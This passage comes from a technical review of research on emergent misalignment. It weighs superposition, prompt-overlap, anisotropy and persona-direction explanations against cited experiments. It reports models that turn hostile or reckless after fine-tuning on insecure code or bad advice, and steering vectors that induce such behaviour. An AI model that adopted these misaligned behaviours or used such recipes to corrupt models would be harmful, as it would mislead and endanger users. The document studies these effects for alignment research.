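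In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) measured how training on some prompts affects answers to others. They trained two Qwen models and a Llama model on about 40,000 math problems and tracked the probability of answers that the original models had written to other problems. As training went on, each update changed these probabilities more, and the correct answers among them became less likely. The models' accuracy on a single attempt improved, but after about 300 steps they solved fewer problems than the original models when both had 256 attempts at each problem.

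Nguyen and colleagues interpret the growing changes as a sign that gradients for different problems became more similar. This is plausible, but the effect of an update depends on the dot product of two gradients, which also grows if the gradients become longer. They didn't compute the gradients' cosines because doing so for whole models takes a lot of computation. The direction of the effect is also hard to explain with a simple geometric account. Rewarding correct answers to some problems made the original model's correct answers to others less likely, so the overlap didn't just spread the rewarded behavior.

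*BPPO* (2026) compares gradients by cosine similarity in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO on grade-school math. It uses 16 answers per prompt and reports the gradient similarity between answers to the same prompt, divided by the average similarity between answers to different prompts. The gradients of two correct answers pointed in more similar directions than those of a correct and an incorrect answer. But the ratio doesn't show how similar gradients are across different prompts, which is what matters for anisotropy.

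These experiments all stay within one kind of task. In o3-mini, rewarding wrong answers caused broad misalignment. To connect the experiments with that result, researchers would have to measure how an update that rewards bad answers in one domain affects responses to prompts in another, and how much of that effect disappears when the common mean is removed.

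## Overlap between particular features and prompts

Two features or two prompts can overlap even without a common mean. The direction for insecure code could lie close to the direction for hostile language, or the hidden state for a question about investing could be similar to the one for a question about insurance. Either overlap would spread the effects of training to some behaviors or prompts more than others.

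### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers often treat a hidden state as a sum of features, which are directions that each stand for a recognizable property of the text, such as being in French:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how active the feature is. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that when each feature is rarely active, small networks use these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. This is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others that overlap with it seem slightly active too. A network can remove much of the interference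 with a nonlinear step that sets small values to zero.

Overlapping features are hard to find by looking at single coordinates. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat h$ and penalizes activity, so $\sigma$ leaves most features at zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the same for every text, so it can represent the common mean while the features represent how texts differ. *Gemma Scope* (2024) is a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The smallest have about 16,000 features, while a hidden state in Gemma-2 2B has 2,304 dimensions.

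### Close pairs in an isotropic space

When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five rarely active features in two dimensions, it arranged them as a pentagon. A 2,000-dimensional space could be divided into 1,000 perpendicular planes, each with its own regular pentagon of features. If each hidden state contains one of these 5,000 features, and all are equally common and equally strong, the hidden states have a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction. Their average cosine is 0 and their IsoScore is 1, but each feature still has a cosine of 0.31 with two others.

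Conversely, hidden states can share a large common mean even if all the feature directions are perpendicular to one another. Average cosines between hidden states are therefore weak evidence of whether the feature for insecure code lies near one for hostility.

Overlaps in real models are small on average. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured the overlap between rows of the unembedding matrix in four model families. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to one over the number of dimensions, as it would for random directions. But in their small test networks, rare features kept larger overlaps than common ones, so some pairs can be close even when the average overlap is low.

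### How strengthening one feature could raise another

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose that such pairs cause emergent misalignment. Suppose fine-tuning on insecure code pushes a hidden state along the insecure-code feature by an amount $\alpha$:

$$\Delta h \approx \alpha\, d_{\text{insecure}}$$

The activity of any other feature $j$, measured by a dot product, then changes by

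$$\Delta f_j = d_j \cdot \Delta h \approx \alpha\, (d_j \cdot d_{\text{insecure}})$$

When two feature directions have length 1, their dot product equals their cosine. If the cosine between the insecure-code feature and a hostile-language feature is 0.2, raising the first by 1 raises the second by 0.2. Fine-tuning on insecure code could therefore make the model hostile even though none of its training examples are.

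Feature overlap could explain why the change takes a particular direction, which anisotropy alone can't. But the derivation compares two features within the same hidden state, so it doesn't explain why training on code should strengthen the insecure-code feature when a user says they are bored. The common mean could explain this by spreading the effect of training to unrelated prompts, in which case the broad change would depend on both anisotropy and feature overlap.

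The derivation is also linear. If later layers set small increases to zero, as Elhage and colleagues' networks do, an increase of 0.2 might not affect behavior. The derivation also assumes that the same features describe the model before and after fine-tuning.

#### Why the two features might be close

Minegishi and colleagues argue that features lie close together when they often occur together in text. They suggest that people who discuss insecure coding practices in informal forums often use hostile language, but didn't measure how often this happens.

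The evidence for the general principle is mixed. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, networks tended to represent features that occur together in perpendicular directions, and used similar directions only when there were too few dimensions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used more realistic data. They trained small networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, and words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were clearest when the networks had few dimensions or when training kept their weights small.

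Overlap between related words can even be useful. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas", and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it. Language models therefore plausibly place related features close together, but this doesn't establish that they do so with insecure code and hostility.

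### Similarity between insecure-code and toxic features

To find features for insecure code, Minegishi and colleagues showed a model code examples, each followed by a request to classify the code as secure or insecure. They selected the 100 features whose activity at the last token correlated most with the insecure label. They similarly selected 100 toxic features, using texts with very high and very low toxicity scores. To compare two groups, they averaged the highest cosine similarities between features in one group and features in the other.

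In Gemma-2 2B, the similarity to toxic features was 0.209 for insecure-code features and 0.047 for secure-code features. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions would score about 0.05, because the highest of 100 random cosines is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. The secure-code features were therefore no more similar to the toxic ones than random directions would be, while the insecure-code features scored about four times as high. A component shared by all feature directions would have raised both scores, so it can't explain the difference.

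In this model, features for incorrect advice were also closer to the toxic features than those for correct advice. Their similarities were 0.254 for health, 0.270 for career and 0.280 for legal advice, compared with about 0.05 for correct advice.

However, the average of 0.209 could come from some features belonging to both groups, rather than from insecure-code features lying moderately close to toxic ones. A feature has a cosine of 1 with itself, so if 17 of the 100 features were shared, the average would be 0.209 even if the other 83 were only as close to toxic features as the secure-code features are. The paper doesn't mention removing shared features. A feature that responds to both insecure code and toxic text could still help explain emergent misalignment, but it wouldn't be evidence that different features overlap.

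The content of the features also raises doubts. Automatic descriptions of the insecure-code features mention file paths, user permissions and even measurements in scientific experiments. The toxic features mostly make swear words more likely, but the misaligned answers from Gemma-2 2B include a plan to start a cult and a claim that women shouldn't hold power, neither of which involves swearing. Closeness to features for swearing is therefore at best an indirect measure of closeness to this behavior.

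Sparse autoencoders are also imperfect. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. According to *Aligned Training* (2026), separate training runs can also produce quite different sets of features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links whether a feature reappears in other runs to how crowded its surroundings are. This especially matters for an argument about close neighbors, so the comparison is worth repeating with several autoencoders for the same layer.

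### Whether similarity predicts misalignment

Minegishi and colleagues made the same comparison in five models. They report the number of misaligned answers rather than a percentage:

| Model | Insecure code's similarity to toxic features | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 63 | 16 |
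| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.303 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 81 | 11 |

Within the Gemma family, higher similarity goes with more misaligned answers, but across all five models the correlation is only 0.03. Llama-3.1 8B has by far the highest similarity but gave 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss 20B gave 81 with a similarity of 0.168. The sparse autoencoders for the three families differ in size and design, so their cosines aren't strictly comparable. Without comparisons across families, only three Gemma models remain as evidence that similarity predicts how susceptible a model is.

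The pattern within the Gemma family also changes with the training data. Gemma-2 9B gave more misaligned answers than Gemma-2 2B after fine-tuning on incorrect health advice (546 against 297), career advice (503 against 419) and legal advice (538 against 347). If the 9B model resisted insecure code because its features lie farther apart, we might expect it to resist bad advice too.

The secure-code results are an even clearer problem for the feature-overlap explanation. After fine-tuning on secure code, Gemma-2 2B gave 56 misaligned answers, more than half as many as after insecure code, although the similarity between secure-code and toxic features was at chance level. Something other than similarity to toxic features must have caused those answers. Fine-tuning of any kind may have weakened the small model's earlier safety training. Feature overlap could explain at most the 41 additional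 misaligned answers after insecure code.

Minegishi and colleagues also tracked Gemma-2 2B's hidden states on the evaluation questions during training. As misaligned answers became more common, the hidden states moved toward the insecure-code and toxic features, but not toward the secure-code features. This is evidence that training on code changes the hidden states for questions unrelated to code. But we can't tell from this result whether the hidden states moved toward the toxic features because these overlap with the insecure-code features or because training strengthened them directly.

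The researchers call their analysis "primarily correlational". They did not move features closer together or farther apart and observe the effect on misalignment, so their conclusion that emergent misalignment arises from superposition is stronger than their evidence.

Some features rise alongside misalignment without causing it, so *BLOCK-EM* (2026) screens features for causal effects. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found that the amount by which harmful fine-tuning strengthened a feature didn't predict whether steering with it would make a model misaligned. The features that caused misalignment when used for steering were all in middle layers. Minegishi and colleagues found the highest similarity to toxic features in early layers, which may not be where the behavior originates.

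### Removing the data nearest toxic features

Minegishi and colleagues' most practical test used the geometry to choose training data. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half whose hidden states were most similar to toxic features, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest. They compared this with removing a random half and with removing examples that a language-model judge considered dangerous:

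| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 87 | 1.7045 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.7657 |
| Filtered by a language-model judge | 59 | 1.8195 |
| Half nearest toxic features removed | 57 | 1.7601 |

Removing the nearest half reduced misaligned answers by 34.5%, far more than random removal did. In Gemma-2 9B, the same method reduced them from 62 to 27, compared with 53 after random removal.

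The advantage over the judge is only two answers, too small to mean much. The judge's instructions listed violence, sexual content and criminal planning, and excluded code that was merely buggy or badly written. A judge instructed to look for security holes might have done better.

The filter may also have worked simply by removing insecure code. Gemma-2 2B gave 56 misaligned answers after training on secure code alone and 57 after training on the filtered data. But the model trained on the filtered data predicted insecure code slightly better than the one trained on a random half, which would be surprising if the filter had removed nearly all the insecure examples. Researchers could test this by applying the filter to insecure code alone and checking whether the examples nearest toxic features cause more misalignment than the rest.

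The common mean probably had little effect on the filter, even though the filter compared raw hidden states with toxic feature directions. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) warns that cosines computed without centering can mislead in language models, but the common mean adds about the same amount to every example's dot product with a toxic feature, so it should barely change which examples rank highest.

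### Training on text that activates harmful features

If slightly strengthening a harmful feature through a neighbor can make a model misaligned, strengthening it directly should work at least as well. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* partly tests this. Its researchers had found 23 features that made models misaligned when added to the hidden states. They searched a million web documents for those that activated each feature most. These included stories about villains and accounts of domination.

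Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents made the targeted feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but the models often produced something like web text instead of answering. For three of the features, the researchers then paired documents with suitable prompts and had a language model clean up the text while preserving its content. The highest misalignment rate across several training settings was 4.58%, in a run where 32% of the answers were incoherent.

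The results were different when GPT-4o-mini used the same documents only as inspiration for new questions and answers. Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time, and fewer than 10% of its answers were incoherent. With questions and answers inspired by random documents, the misalignment rate was 3.96%. The subject of the documents mattered, but text that activates a harmful feature wasn't enough to make the models coherently misaligned.

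The researchers couldn't tell whether the new pairs worked better because of their format or because a language model wrote them. They knew of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written data caused emergent misalignment, but Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment in models fine-tuned on people's answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. So the training text doesn't have to be machine-written, and it may matter more that the text answers a question.

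### Overlap between training and test prompts

Zhang and colleagues studied overlap between whole prompts instead of individual features. In the original model, they found the 128 main directions along which the hidden states of the training prompts vary. For a test prompt with hidden state $a$, they subtracted the training prompts' mean $\mu$ and calculated what fraction of the remaining length lies within those directions:

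$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|P(a-\mu)\|}{\|a-\mu\|}$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of a vector within the 128 directions. If $a-\mu$ were $(3, 4)$ and the training prompts varied only along the first axis, the overlap would be $3/5 = 0.6$. The subtraction removes the common mean, so the overlap measures only other similarities between the prompts.

Fine-tuning shifted prompts with more overlap in ways that were easier to reconstruct from the training prompts' shifts. The table gives the percentage of variation in reconstruction quality that a fitted curve explained, averaged over three combinations of model, training data and test questions:

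| Hidden states | Overlap with training directions | Overlap with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 32, last token | 83.9% | 3.4% |
| Layer 32, average over tokens | 24.6% | 9.0% |
| Layer 64, last token | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Layer 64, average over tokens | 17.7% | 1.0% |

The result for the last token at layer 32 is strong, and remained 72.7% with only 16 directions. Similarities other than the common mean evidently affect how training on one prompt changes another. But the relation is much weaker at layer 64, the final layer, which determines the next token, so prompt overlap may tell us much less about the model's answers than the 84% suggests. All three combinations also used 32-billion-parameter Qwen models with LoRA.

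We would expect such a relation if fine-tuning changes hidden states in a roughly linear way. If a test prompt's hidden state is halfway between those of two training prompts, its shift would then be halfway between their shifts, whether the training answers were harmful, helpful or in French. We can therefore use the relation to learn how a change spreads, but not what kind of behavior spreads.

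The result is also consistent with a shift common to all prompts. When Zhang and colleagues reconstructed a test prompt's shift, they added back the average shift of the training prompts. In a separate test, they added this average shift to the test prompts' original hidden states. This brought the states closer to their fine-tuned values at layer 32, although there were exceptions at layer 64.

Zhang and colleagues could also partly predict how harmless the answers to each question would be after fine-tuning. Their regressions used only the original models' hidden states for the questions and explained 22% to 52% of the variation in harmlessness scores. Because the researchers fitted these regressions to scores from models that were already misaligned, the results can show which questions are most vulnerable, but not why the training made answers harmful.

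The chemistry data separates the effect of prompts from the effect of answers. Zhang and colleagues paired the same questions with either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answers. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, but the lowest-voted answers caused more. The questions were identical, so their overlap with any test prompt was too, and the difference must come from the answers. Prompt overlap can help explain which questions fine-tuning affects, but it doesn't determine whether the model becomes more hostile or more helpful.

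## A shared character direction as a rival explanation

Training on different answers to the same chemistry questions caused different amounts of misalignment, so the answers must matter. A rival to the geometric explanation is that the model learns from the answers what kind of person is writing. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of people, and predicting it well requires some representation of the writer. If fine-tuning on reckless medical advice changes that representation, and the model uses it for every answer, then answers about money or politics will change too. This can happen even if the hidden states for medicine and politics aren't similar.

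### Why bad data could change the character

In February 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah gave a general form of this idea, which they call the persona selection model. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, fine-tuning on bad answers moves the selection toward characters who would give such answers.

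Bayes' rule shows why the selected character might be bad in general. For two characters $c_1$ and $c_2$ and training data $D$,

$$\frac{P(c_1 \mid D)}{P(c_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} \cdot \frac{P(D \mid c_1)}{P(D \mid c_2)}$$

Suppose a reckless character starts out 1,000 times less probable than a careful one, but is ten times as likely to give each bad answer. After three bad answers the two are equally probable, and after six the reckless one is 1,000 times more probable. A character who is reckless about everything and one who is reckless only about medicine fit bad medical advice equally well, so the data doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, and the one that pretraining made more probable remains more probable. This calculation formalizes Owain Evans's argument about odd characters. Gradient descent doesn't actually apply Bayes' rule, so the calculation suggests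 the direction of the change but not its speed.

The educational control fits this account well. A careful teacher would also write insecure code for a student who asked for it, so the code is little evidence of bad character. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, used a similar reframing with Qwen2.5-32B. When they presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise during LoRA training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero, and was also zero in two further runs. The reframing also weakened the narrow behavior, as insecure code fell from about 28% to 10% of the model's coherent code.

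The account also applies to changes unrelated to harm. Someone who uses outdated bird names probably lives in an earlier era, which could explain why training a model on those names produced 19th-century answers.

### Character directions in misaligned models

Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation by using sparse autoencoders to compare GPT-4o's hidden states before and after harmful fine-tuning. They found several "misaligned persona" features, and steering with these features changed how misaligned the model was. A toxic persona feature had the strongest effect, and its activity also predicted whether a fine-tuned model would be misaligned.

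A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the 1,000 features whose activity had decreased the most. Strengthening some of these made misaligned models aligned again. Misalignment therefore seems to involve weaker features of a helpful assistant as well as stronger features of a bad character.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues used a simpler method in 2025. They took a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and subtracted its average hidden state on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the original chat model's hidden states made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. They also tested misaligned models with the hidden states' component along such a direction set to zero. Removing a direction found in one medical model this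 way reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model trained on extreme-sports advice, even though the second model also had far larger adapters.

This transfer is good evidence that the two models had something in common. But the same researchers found that a rank-1 adapter that caused misalignment wrote to the hidden states along a direction whose cosine with the extracted one was only 0.04. The cosine between the two directions' effects rose to 0.42 in later layers. Different changes can therefore lead to similar behavior because of how later layers process them.

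Different harmful datasets also produce similar weight updates. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports relatively high cosine similarities between them, and models interpolated between two of these fine-tunes remained coherent and broadly misaligned. This is weaker evidence for a shared character, because anisotropy could contribute to the similarity. A large common mean makes the inputs to a weight matrix more similar, so any similarity between the errors shows up more strongly in the weight updates.

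### A subspace from the untouched model

A direction extracted from a misaligned model might not have existed before fine-tuning. Nadaf avoided this problem by using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model wrote a neutral answer to a question, then processed that answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the writer as carefully cautious. The answer's words were identical both times, so the difference in hidden states came from the description of the writer.

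Nadaf did this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code). He formed a persona subspace for each domain from its four main directions of difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces of different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average. Nadaf reports that this is 657 times the overlap expected between random subspaces, which is 0.00078.

That ratio makes the result look more striking than it is. When he contrasted topics instead of characters, the overlap was 0.455, almost 600 times the random value, and for writing styles it was 0.801. Exceeding the random value is very easy in a model whose hidden states use their space unevenly. The overlap between the shared persona directions and the shared style directions is more useful. It was only 0.182, so the persona subspace is mostly distinct from style.

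#### Removing and adding the subspace

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while projecting a persona subspace out of its hidden states at three middle layers. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the projection replaces each hidden state $h$ with

$$h - QQ^\top h$$

He turned the projection off before testing the model, so the results reflect what the weights had learned. In a separate set of runs, he trained only the matrices that write to the residual stream and removed the subspace from their gradients instead:

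| Training on risky financial advice | Broadly misaligned answers | Reckless answers about finance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% | 90% |
| Persona subspace removed from hidden states | 0.0% | 0% |
| Random subspace removed from hidden states | 27.5% | 89% |
| Only the writing matrices trained | 26.7% | 80% |
| Same, persona subspace removed from gradients | 26.6% | 82% |
| Same, only the persona part of gradients kept | 11.5% | 51% |

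Adding the main persona direction to the untouched model had the opposite effect. With an added vector 20% as long as a typical hidden state, 5.6% of answers were misaligned. At 25% the rate was 19.8%, and at 30% it was 45.4%, with 98% of answers still coherent. Random vectors of the same lengths produced no misaligned answers.

The injection shows that a direction for reckless writers can produce broad misalignment without fine-tuning. It doesn't show that fine-tuning uses this direction, since many steering vectors can produce behavior that training produces in another way. The projection experiment tests this more directly, and the difference between 0.0% and 27.5% is very large.

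In the gradient experiment, preventing the weights from writing in the character subspace made no difference. It should have helped if fine-tuning wrote a bad character straight into the hidden states. The update must therefore write mostly in other directions, which later layers turn into a change of character. This agrees with the low cosine that Soligo and Turner's group found for their rank-1 adapter.

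#### Limits of the projection experiment

The most serious limitation, shown in the last column of the table, is that removing the subspace also stopped the model from giving reckless financial advice. We can't learn much about why a narrow behavior would spread from a model that fails to learn it. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser in one domain is already part of the same disposition. That is possible, but the projection might also have removed the model's ability to play any bad character.

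The random control is also weaker than it seems. A random subspace with four dimensions out of 5,120 contains about 0.08% of a hidden state's squared length, and the persona subspace contains considerably more. Removing the persona subspace therefore disturbed the model more, whatever that subspace represents. This matters for anisotropy because removing a subspace that contains part of the common mean removes that part from every hidden state. Nadaf did not run a control that removed an equally large part of the hidden states along directions unrelated to character.

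The subspace also overlaps with a direction for the model's default assistant character (average cosine 0.565). Misalignment stayed at 0.0% when Nadaf removed only the part perpendicular to that direction, so general damage to the assistant character is unlikely to explain the result. But these results come from one researcher and one 14-billion-parameter model. That model had already been instruction-tuned, so we can't determine from these experiments whether pretraining produced the subspace.

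The timing of the projection also matters. When Nadaf projected the subspace out of an already misaligned model, the misalignment rate fell only from 27.9% to 17.7%, compared with 28.2% after removing a random subspace. Either other mechanisms also produce misalignment in the finished model, or projection is less effective at that stage.

Drake and Eberstadt partly answer the objection about narrow behavior. They projected a single persona direction out of Qwen2.5-32B's hidden states during LoRA training on insecure code. This reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while projecting out a random direction reduced them only to 4.4%. Insecure code made up 8.0% of coherent code, against 10.4% in the random control. The effect is smaller than Nadaf's, but here the model learned much of the narrow task and still became less misaligned elsewhere. In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues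 had reported a roughly tenfold reduction in misalignment with a related method, concept ablation fine-tuning, which projects out directions that people have inspected and judged unwanted.

#### Spreading bad data over several domains

Nadaf also argues that the character account makes the distinctive prediction that more varied bad advice will have a larger effect, because bad advice in four domains is stronger evidence of a bad character than the same amount in one. When he held the total amount of bad data fixed, training on four domains together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than adding up four separately trained adapters did.

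This is weak evidence for choosing between the accounts, because a common mean could also make varied data spread further. Take the earlier example, in which the common mean has a squared length of 0.6 and each domain's mean has 0.1. If a linear layer trains until it fits $K$ harmful domains, its output in a new domain changes by

$$\frac{6K}{6K+1}$$

of the change in the trained ones, which is 86% for one domain and 96% for four. The measured effect was also fragile. It changed sign when Nadaf used the margin between misaligned and aligned answers, and the models' written answers did not reliably confirm it.

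### Evidence against a single direction

Drake and Eberstadt extracted a separate persona direction for each of four kinds of training data: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice. After they corrected for uneven variance, the code and medical directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs had similarities of 0.03 to 0.12. Directions from repeated training runs on code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other, so random variation between runs can't explain the low values. They conclude that the personas form a partly shared subspace, in which each dataset mostly has its own direction.

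Their interventions are consistent with this. In a model misaligned by bad medical advice, projecting out the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but projecting out the direction from insecure code did not reduce them. This seems to conflict with the successful transfer from medical to sports advice in the 14-billion-parameter model. The two groups used different models and training methods, which could explain the difference. A greater similarity between medical and sports advice probably doesn't explain it, since Drake and Eberstadt's medical direction had a cosine of only 0.10 with the sports direction, less than with the code direction.

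A direction from an untouched model also had less effect in their experiments than in Nadaf's. They built one using Runjin Chen and colleagues' 2025 method for finding persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Adding it to the untouched 32-billion-parameter model made 11.5% of answers misaligned, but projecting it out of the medical model did not reduce misalignment. Adding a direction can therefore cause misalignment even if fine-tuning does not work through that direction.

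Maruyama and Pace found a similar mixture of shared and separate structure in Olmo 3 7B's directions for different kinds of harmful request. Even near the start of pretraining, the directions separated harmful from harmless requests very well, largely because the two sets contained different words. Such directions are therefore easy to misinterpret, and only an intervention can establish that one affects a model's character.

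#### The training method matters

Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is their most important result for the geometric explanation. After training on insecure code, the LoRA models gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned models. Both methods used the same examples and started from the same instruction-tuned model, so the hidden states were equally anisotropic before this training. Anisotropy alone therefore can't explain the difference.

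They propose that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure code as a separate skill, so training uses a character that is already in the model. In one series of runs, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. The higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data better, so rank may not be the only cause. The pattern doesn't extend to all data. Training on bad medical advice produced 25% misaligned answers with LoRA and 22% with full fine-tuning. The pattern also didn't appear in Qwen models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, where misalignment after training on insecure code stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

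To test whether the persona direction lowers the training loss, they moved the hidden states along it and measured the change in loss. In the original model, moving toward the persona reduced the loss more on insecure code than on secure code, and moving in a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning on each of the four datasets, the loss depended on the persona least for code and most for medical advice, and the datasets ranked in the same order by misalignment rate. Two rankings of four datasets would match by chance one time in 24, so this is suggestive at best.

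#### When steering away increases misalignment

Drake and Eberstadt found that pushing models away from a bad persona during training increased misalignment, although this might be expected to reduce misalignment if the persona causes it. They subtracted a multiple of the persona direction from the hidden states while fully fine-tuning the models on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over three runs, and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Random vectors of the same length lowered misalignment.

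The researchers offer a plausible explanation that reconciles this result with the character account, which it appears to refute. Suppose the model fits the training data best with a value of 3 along the persona direction, and the intervention subtracts 2 on every pass. The weights then have to supply 5 to fit the data, and they keep supplying 5 once the subtraction stops. Chen and colleagues had done the reverse, adding an unwanted persona vector during training so that the weights needed to change less in that direction to fit the data.

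Projection doesn't create this problem in the same way. It sets the component to zero whatever its size, so enlarging it has no benefit at that layer. That could be why projection reduced misalignment and subtraction increased it, although the experiments also differed in training data and in whether they used LoRA.

Steering toward the persona did not always produce misalignment either. When Drake and Eberstadt did this to the 32-billion-parameter model during full fine-tuning on insecure code, 0.5% of its answers were misaligned, the same as without steering. The direction clearly affects what training produces, but movement along it during training isn't enough to make a model misaligned.

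### Whether a character direction is a form of anisotropy

Both explanations involve a direction that unrelated prompts share, but the methods for finding character directions remove the most obvious link between the two explanations. Each method subtracts one average hidden state from another, and the common mean appears in both averages, so it cancels.

Concentrated variance does not cancel. If hidden states vary much more along a few directions than along others, then almost any two differences will tend to lie along those few directions. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the space until ordinary variation is equally large in every direction. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the hidden states, a direction $u$ becomes

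$$\tilde u = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,u$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The directions $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98. Whitening turns them into $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are perpendicular.

In Drake and Eberstadt's measurements, whitening reduced the cosine between the financial and sports personas from 0.57 to 0.04. It reduced the cosine between persona directions from a base model and an instruction-tuned model, both trained on insecure code, from 0.80 to 0.31. Anisotropy therefore explains much of the apparent agreement between character directions, but some agreement remains after whitening. The raw overlap also still matters in practice, because projecting out one direction removes part of another in proportion to their raw cosine.

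Nadaf tested a different kind of shared component. He compared how three models shifted after separate training on medical, financial and sports advice. The shifts had an average similarity of 0.90, both before and after he removed the common-mode component, which any two shifts would be expected to share. For random adapters, removing it reduced the similarity from 0.16 to 0.11. A generic shift therefore can't account for the similarity between the misaligned models' shifts.

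The common mode here, like the common-mode offset from preference training, is part of the change that fine-tuning caused, so removing it doesn't show whether the original common mean helped that change spread. Random adapters also haven't been trained to answer questions, so part of the 0.90 could come from training on short advice of any kind. Adapters trained on good advice would make a better comparison.

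#### Large directions and influential directions

Anisotropy describes where hidden states are large, whereas the character account concerns which directions affect behavior. For a direction $v$ of length 1, these are separate quantities:

$$\text{size} = \mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot h)^2\big], \qquad \text{influence} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|J v\|^2\big]$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to the hidden state. A direction can be large with little influence, or small with a great deal. For a character direction, the influence also has to push behavior the same way on many different prompts.

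In Drake and Eberstadt's models, the direction that accounted for most of the change in hidden states did not explain which models became misaligned. When they fine-tuned an instruction-tuned model on code, the change in its hidden states had a cosine of −0.75 to −0.80 with the direction from the base model to the instruction-tuned model. This held for secure and insecure code, and for LoRA and full fine-tuning. More than half of the squared length of the change therefore lay along this direction in every case, yet only LoRA training on insecure code caused much misalignment. The change from that training had a cosine of only 0.11 with the persona direction, so that direction accounted for about 1% of its squared length. On a second set of texts, the persona component was slightly negative, though still higher for insecure code than for secure code.

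The biggest shared shift was thus mostly harmless, and a much smaller one tracked the misalignment. Direction also mattered in Nadaf's injections, where a persona vector and a random vector of equal length had completely different effects. He also found that changing the model's weights along eight directions that harmful fine-tuning had used altered its predictions about seven times as much as changing them along random directions. However, those eight directions came from models that were already misaligned, and harmless fine-tuning might favor directions to which the model is equally sensitive.

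A character component present in every answer is part of the common mean, but it can be too small for the usual measures to detect. If it makes up 5% of a hidden state's length, it adds only $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to the average cosine between unrelated answers. Such a component could affect every answer in a model with an average cosine of 0.6 or in one with an average cosine near 0.

#### How both accounts could be true

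The two accounts could describe different parts of the same process. In a single layer, the common mean spreads a change to unrelated prompts, while the average error determines the change's direction. If that direction encodes recklessness, the model becomes more reckless about everything, but if later layers don't use the direction, the change spreads without a noticeable effect. Nadaf's gradient experiment suggests that the real process is less direct, with the update writing in other directions that later layers convert into a change of character. The common mean could still explain why the change spreads, and the average error could still determine what kind of change it is.

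This combination fits the evidence better than anisotropy alone because it explains why insecure and educational code have different effects in the same model, and why most of the shift in hidden states can be harmless. Anisotropy then plays a smaller role and may not always be necessary. Soligo and Turner's steering vectors acted on every prompt by design, yet training still favored the one that made the model generally misaligned. The similarity of the hidden states could not explain that preference, but a character that later layers use for every subject could.

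## Experiments that make hidden states more or less isotropic

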